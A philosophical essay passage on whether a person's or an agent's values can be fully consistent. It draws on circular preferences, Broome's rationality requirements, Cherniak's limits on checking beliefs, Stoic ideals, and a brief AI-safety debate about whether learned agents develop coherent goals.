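Suppose the accountant is thinking of changing jobs. She has offers from three firms and cares about pay, interesting work and living close to her brother. She ranks the firms like this:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
| Interesting work | Firm B | Firm C | Firm A |
| Closeness to her brother | Firm C | Firm A | Firm B |

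She decides to prefer whichever firm wins on two of the three counts. Firm A beats firm B on pay and closeness, firm B beats firm C on pay and interest, and firm C beats firm A on interest and closeness. Her preferences therefore run in a circle, even though each of her three rankings is orderly.

Three voters with these rankings would produce the same circle if they decided by majority. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questions the common assumption that only groups have this sort of trouble and that a single person's choices are much easier to make sense of. A person with several conflicting values resembles a committee in some ways, and she may have to decide without any agreed procedure.

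People's preferences are sometimes circular. Kenneth May asked students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Some preferred the first partner to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), May concluded that in many economic situations a scale of utility cannot represent people's real preferences even approximately.

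Psychologists have since disputed how often people's preferences are truly circular, because people don't always choose the same way twice. Suppose the accountant thinks only about pay on a third of days, only about interest on another third, and only about her brother on the rest. On any one day her ranking contains no circle. But over many days she will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A researcher who pooled her answers would find a circle, even though her ranking had only changed from day to day.

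A person can also do something that committees find difficult, which is to compare how much each consideration matters. Suppose the accountant scores the firms out of ten:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Interesting work | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Closeness to her brother | 5 | 1 | 9 |

These scores fit her earlier rankings. If pay matters twice as much to her as each of the other two, the totals are 25 for A, 22 for B and 19 for C. If closeness matters twice as much, C wins with 26, followed by A with 21 and B with 17. Whatever weights she chooses, her overall ranking can't be circular, because it follows the order of the totals.

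Someone who agreed with Berlin would object that these scores assume the common measure he denied. But the woman choosing a job can avoid the circle without a common measure, by deciding on pay alone and using the other two considerations only to break ties. This ranks A first, B second and C third, but it means she would give up any amount of interesting work for one more pound a year.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule that always turns voters' rankings into a single ranking and meets a few modest conditions lets one voter decide everything. That would be intolerable in an election. Within one person, letting a single value decide everything may be narrow-minded, but it isn't unfair to anyone, because her interest in pay and her interest in her work are not people with a right to be heard. The circle therefore shows that one natural way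 of combining values can fail, not that combining them is logically impossible.

### Rules that ask for too much

John Broome, who invented the traveller Maurice, also developed a theory of rationality as a set of requirements on a person's attitudes. One of them, which he calls Enkrasia, requires her to intend to do whatever she believes she ought to do and believes is up to her. Another, Persistence of Intention, requires her to keep an intention unless she reconsiders it or something cancels it, such as discovering that she can't carry it out. Both sound reasonable, because they rule out ignoring her own judgment and dropping her plans without reconsidering them.

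Heinzelmann argues that they can conflict. A dieter is going to her boss's banquet and has to order by lunchtime. She believes she ought to skip dessert, but she is tempted and orders it anyway. Changing the order would waste time and seem rude to her host. She therefore also believes that she ought not to think about the matter again, and she intends not to. Nothing changes before dinner, when she faces these demands:

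- She believes she ought to skip dessert, so she must intend to skip it.
- She intended at lunchtime to eat it, so she must either still intend to eat it or reconsider.
- She believes she ought not to reconsider, so she must intend not to.

She cannot fully comply with all of these at once. She could avoid the conflict by giving up one of her two beliefs, but she may have good evidence for both. The nutritional information on the menu supports skipping dessert, and her host's expectant face supports leaving the question alone.

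However, the dieter had already broken Enkrasia at lunchtime, when she ordered the dessert against her own judgment. Someone who had never done anything like that would not be in her position. The example shows that one lapse can make it impossible for a person to be consistent for a while, but it doesn't show that nobody could be consistent from the start.

Heinzelmann answers that a theory of rationality should also help people who have slipped. By Broome's requirements, the dieter is irrational whether she politely declines the dessert or smears it in her host's face. It is fair to object that these requirements give the dieter little guidance, but that doesn't make consistency any less possible.

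Broome could also limit Persistence of Intention to intentions that a person formed rationally, which would free the dieter to skip dessert. Heinzelmann thinks this would be too restrictive, and borrows an example from Bratman. Someone irrationally sets off for one concert instead of another, stops on the way to think again, and finds that she is much closer to the one she chose, so it is now rational for her to carry on. This objection seems weak, because the revised requirement would not forbid her to carry on, and being closer gives her a new reason to do so.

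Agamemnon's conflict doesn't depend on an earlier lapse. If he believes that he ought to kill his daughter and that he ought to spare her, Enkrasia requires him to intend both, but another of Broome's requirements forbids contradictory intentions. According to Heinzelmann, Broome accepts that a person in this position cannot be rational.

Suspending Enkrasia whenever someone believes that her duties conflict would excuse too much. Heinzelmann imagines a woman who believes she ought to volunteer for Doctors Without Borders and for Amnesty International but cannot do both. She keeps putting off the decision, and meanwhile follows a friend to a local charity where volunteers get free cake but do work she finds ethically dubious. She seems irrational because she fails to do what she believes she ought to do.

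Agamemnon's conflict is a matter of logic, since nobody who held his beliefs could satisfy all the requirements. An agent who never formed such beliefs could satisfy the requirements, but whether she forms those beliefs depends partly on what happens to her. So this argument also makes full consistency depend on luck.

Heinzelmann prefers a different theory, in which being rational means responding well to the reasons one has. Agamemnon can then be rational in believing that he faces a dilemma, and in grieving over whatever he does. This is more humane than telling him to drop one of his beliefs. But he is still inconsistent, so the theory replaces consistency with a different goal.

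### Too much to check

Even an agent with good judgment and good luck would still have a lot to keep consistent. Cherniak (1988, *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*) calculated what it would take to check a set of beliefs for contradictions with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. The table for one statement has two lines, and each further independent statement doubles its length.

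Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had been running since the big bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked just under 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> lines. A table for 138 independent statements has 2<sup>138</sup> lines, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>, so the computer would not have finished it. With the current estimate of about 13.8 billion years, it would not have finished the table for 137 statements either. People have far more beliefs than that. Cherniak guessed that an adult's mind contains about 3 million items of all kinds, including about 100,000 in its structure of goals.

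The calculation makes the task look harder than it is, because truth tables are a very slow method. Unrelated statements don't need to share a table. If 140 statements fall into ten unrelated groups of 14, the ten tables have only 163,840 lines altogether, which an ordinary computer can check almost instantly. But it is hard to know which statements are unrelated. For example, the accountant's rules about clients would seem unrelated to her loyalty to her brother, but the two could conflict if he became a client.

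People seem to divide up their beliefs roughly this way. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) describes a standard psychological model in which a person can think about only around six items at once. Only those items can guide what she does or be checked against each other for contradictions. The rest are stored in long-term memory, which is organised something like a filing system. Long before the discovery of penicillin, microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means the bacteria are not growing. They seem to have filed the first fact under contamination and the second under theory, so they didn't consider that a mould might produce something that stops bacteria growing.

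In one of Cherniak's examples, Smith lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. He knows that a flame can ignite petrol, but he is thinking of the match as a source of light.

Smith's mistake comes from dividing memory into compartments, which usually serves people well. Someone who searched her whole memory before every decision would never act in time. Cherniak concludes that "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." But this division can also go too far. If the compartments are many, small and sharply separated, her beliefs become fragmented. If there are only a few large ones, and she uses each in a different kind of situation, she begins to resemble several people.

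So the accountant might cheat at cards because her beliefs about honesty at work don't come to mind during the game. If so, asking her about honesty in both settings on the same evening could help. The psychologist W. J. McGuire proposed that merely asking people to state related beliefs makes them notice contradictions and revise them.

Cherniak's work shows that people cannot make sure their attitudes are all consistent by checking every combination. A set of attitudes can still be consistent if nobody has checked it, but a large set that developed haphazardly is unlikely to be. An agent could improve its chances of consistency by deriving its values from a few principles, because whatever follows validly from consistent principles is also consistent. It would then have to check only the principles and each step of its reasoning. The Stoics hoped for something like this when they treated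 virtue as the only good.

Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks a problem arises before anyone can check for consistency, because people often don't have settled preferences to check. In one experiment, students chose between a job with a salary of $31,500 and 15 days' holiday and one with $36,500 and 5 days. Later they said what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday exactly as attractive as the first job. Most students chose the $36,500 job but then named a salary above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with more holiday. Kim takes results like this as evidence that people construct their preferences when they need them, and that the way they are asked affects which preferences they construct.

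Kim argues that to be coherent across every possible decision, a person would have to evaluate every possible consequence in complete detail, even owning a donkey that wears a blue hat. Nobody can grasp that much detail, and people can't have a duty to do what they are unable to do. For the same reason, they have no duty to rank dog alarms consistently when the alarms are too high-pitched for humans to hear. Kim therefore proposes that the basic demand for coherence applies within one decision, relative to the goals a person brings to it. A man who wants a cheap meal one day and a quick one the next has no duty to make his two rankings of restaurants consistent with each other.

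This is a convincing criticism of a theory that requires people to evaluate everything. But a person can follow a rule that covers cases she has never imagined. An accountant who never takes bribes will refuse a donkey offered as a bribe, even if she has never considered that case. Kim could reply that people have many rules, and that how they should trade them off depends on details they can't foresee. That is probably true of human beings. But having no preference yet about a strange case is different from having an inconsistent one, so Kim's argument shows only that people's preferences are incomplete.

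### Values learned in particular places

A girl whose teachers praise her for owning up, and whose friends laugh when she gets away with cheating, may grow up to be honest in class but cheat at cards. Some writers on AI safety have used this kind of learning to build a general argument against "strong coherence", in which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected value on a single scale that never changes.

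Some writers point out that evolution, learning from rewards and the training of neural networks all strengthen whatever worked in the situations an agent met. An agent that develops this way will have a collection of values that particular contexts trigger, rather than one goal it pursues everywhere. Their main evidence comes from animals. Fear, play and friendship presumably spread because they helped animals leave offspring, yet mammals seem to care about these things for themselves. If a single fixed goal were the best way to run a mind, we might expect evolution to have produced one. These writers conclude that learning is unlikely to produce strongly coherent agents, though they present this as speculation.

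Even if they are right, values that depend on context can still be coherent, like those of Grace's creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays. The argument from learning is a reason to expect different values in different settings, but those values are incoherent only if they require incompatible things.

Critics also reply that an intelligent agent could reorganise what it had learned. If it noticed that acting on some of its values kept undoing what it achieved by acting on others, it would have a reason to reconcile them. Values that were already compatible would also be more effective than the rest, which might gradually change to fit them. The Stoics similarly hoped that reason would shape people's natural impulses.

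Defenders of context-dependent values ask whether people would take a pill that made them maximise one fixed scale. Many would refuse, because they would expect to lose much of what they care about. One critic asks whether people would take a pill that made them a little more coherent. The accountant might be glad of that pill if she kept changing her brother's file back and forth. A person can reasonably refuse the first pill and take the second, because she can want fewer conflicts without wanting a single goal.

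Engineers might also build a strongly coherent agent on purpose, for example by making a program score every plan it considers on one scale and carry out the one that scores highest. This could be inefficient or dangerous, but nothing about how animals learn makes it impossible.

*Coalitional agency*, an essay about how the goals of AI systems might develop, offers a model in which an agent's goals behave like members of a coalition. It makes three assumptions:

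1. An agent's goals act like smaller agents, each of which understands its situation and looks after its own interests.
2. The agent also has a goal of making its other goals more systematic, and this goal has to bargain with them.
3. Outside incentives do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect how strong each goal's bargaining position is.

The essay describes a medieval believer whose main goal is for his soul to go to heaven. If he learns that there are no souls and no heaven, he can drop the goal or change it into a related one, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. If he couldn't drop or change it, he would have to keep acting on increasingly complicated guesses about what he should do if heaven existed. In the coalition model, goals do change, but old ones can keep some influence because they gained it early. Someone may still honour a childhood wish, particularly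 if it costs her little now that she is older and richer.

The essay calls these ideas speculative and says their assumptions are far from obvious. It is doubtful that a goal inside a mind could understand its own situation. It is also unclear why a person should keep a bargain her younger, more ignorant self made. The essay suggests that if she breaks her past self's commitments, she has little reason to expect her future self to keep hers.

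If the bargains hold, a coalition could be quite well integrated, rather like Korsgaard's city, whose citizens want different things but act together through a constitution. The essay also allows for the extreme case of a completely unified agent, whose goal of making everything systematic is strong enough to outweigh its other goals. So the coalition model gives a reason why agents might not become fully unified, but it doesn't rule that out.

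### Aiming at what nobody reaches

People could still use full consistency as a guide even if, for practical reasons, nobody ever achieved it. Doris conceded that a few people might have the traditional virtues, but even they would probably have conflicts they had never noticed. They might also have to revise their values after the kind of unforeseeable change that Millgram describes.

The Stoics said that a sage, a person with complete wisdom and virtue, was rarer than the phoenix, and that everyone else was at best making progress towards that ideal. Chrysippus described someone who has progressed as far as possible without becoming wise and who performs every appropriate action. He said that even this person is not yet happy, because his actions lack the firmness they would have if he were wise.

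In Cicero's *On Ends*, Cato compares people making progress toward virtue to people under water. Someone just below the surface cannot breathe any more than someone at the bottom can, and Cato holds that a person who has nearly reached virtue is as miserable as one who has not begun. Critics found this absurd. If everyone who falls short is equally badly off, it is hard to see why anyone should try to improve.

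The comparison makes sense if the swimmer can eventually reach the air, because he then has a reason to rise even though he can't breathe on the way up. If nobody can reach the surface, rising helps only if being nearer to it is better in itself. Someone who thinks full consistency is unattainable must therefore give up the strict Stoic view and accept that partial consistency is worth having. This is easy enough to accept, since an accountant who still cheats at cards saves two hours a day if she stops undoing her own work.

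Kim also asks how rational a person is, rather than whether she is rational. But Kim doubts that people do better merely by becoming coherent across more and more decisions, and asks what they would achieve by it. Resolving a conflict that keeps wasting someone's time has an obvious benefit, but reconciling her taste in holiday food with her taste in weekday lunches may achieve nothing.

An ideal can help to find faults even if it is a poor model to imitate. Seneca's single standard was like a builder's straight-edge, which shows where a wall bulges even though no wall is perfectly flat. The comparison is less helpful for correcting faults. Correcting one part of a person's values can easily make another part worse, which rarely happens when a builder flattens part of a wall. The accountant, for example, could remove the conflict between her brother and her books by ceasing to care about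 her brother.

A person can move closer to full consistency and become worse. Heinzelmann mentions a proposal that people with conflicting requirements should satisfy as many as they can. This might help the dieter at her banquet, but it would be a bad rule for deciding what to care about or which situations to enter. In another of Heinzelmann's examples, a doctor refuses to work on an overcrowded coronavirus ward because she wants to avoid deciding which patients get a ventilator. Her refusal may keep her values from conflicting, but it also leaves the ward with one fewer doctor.
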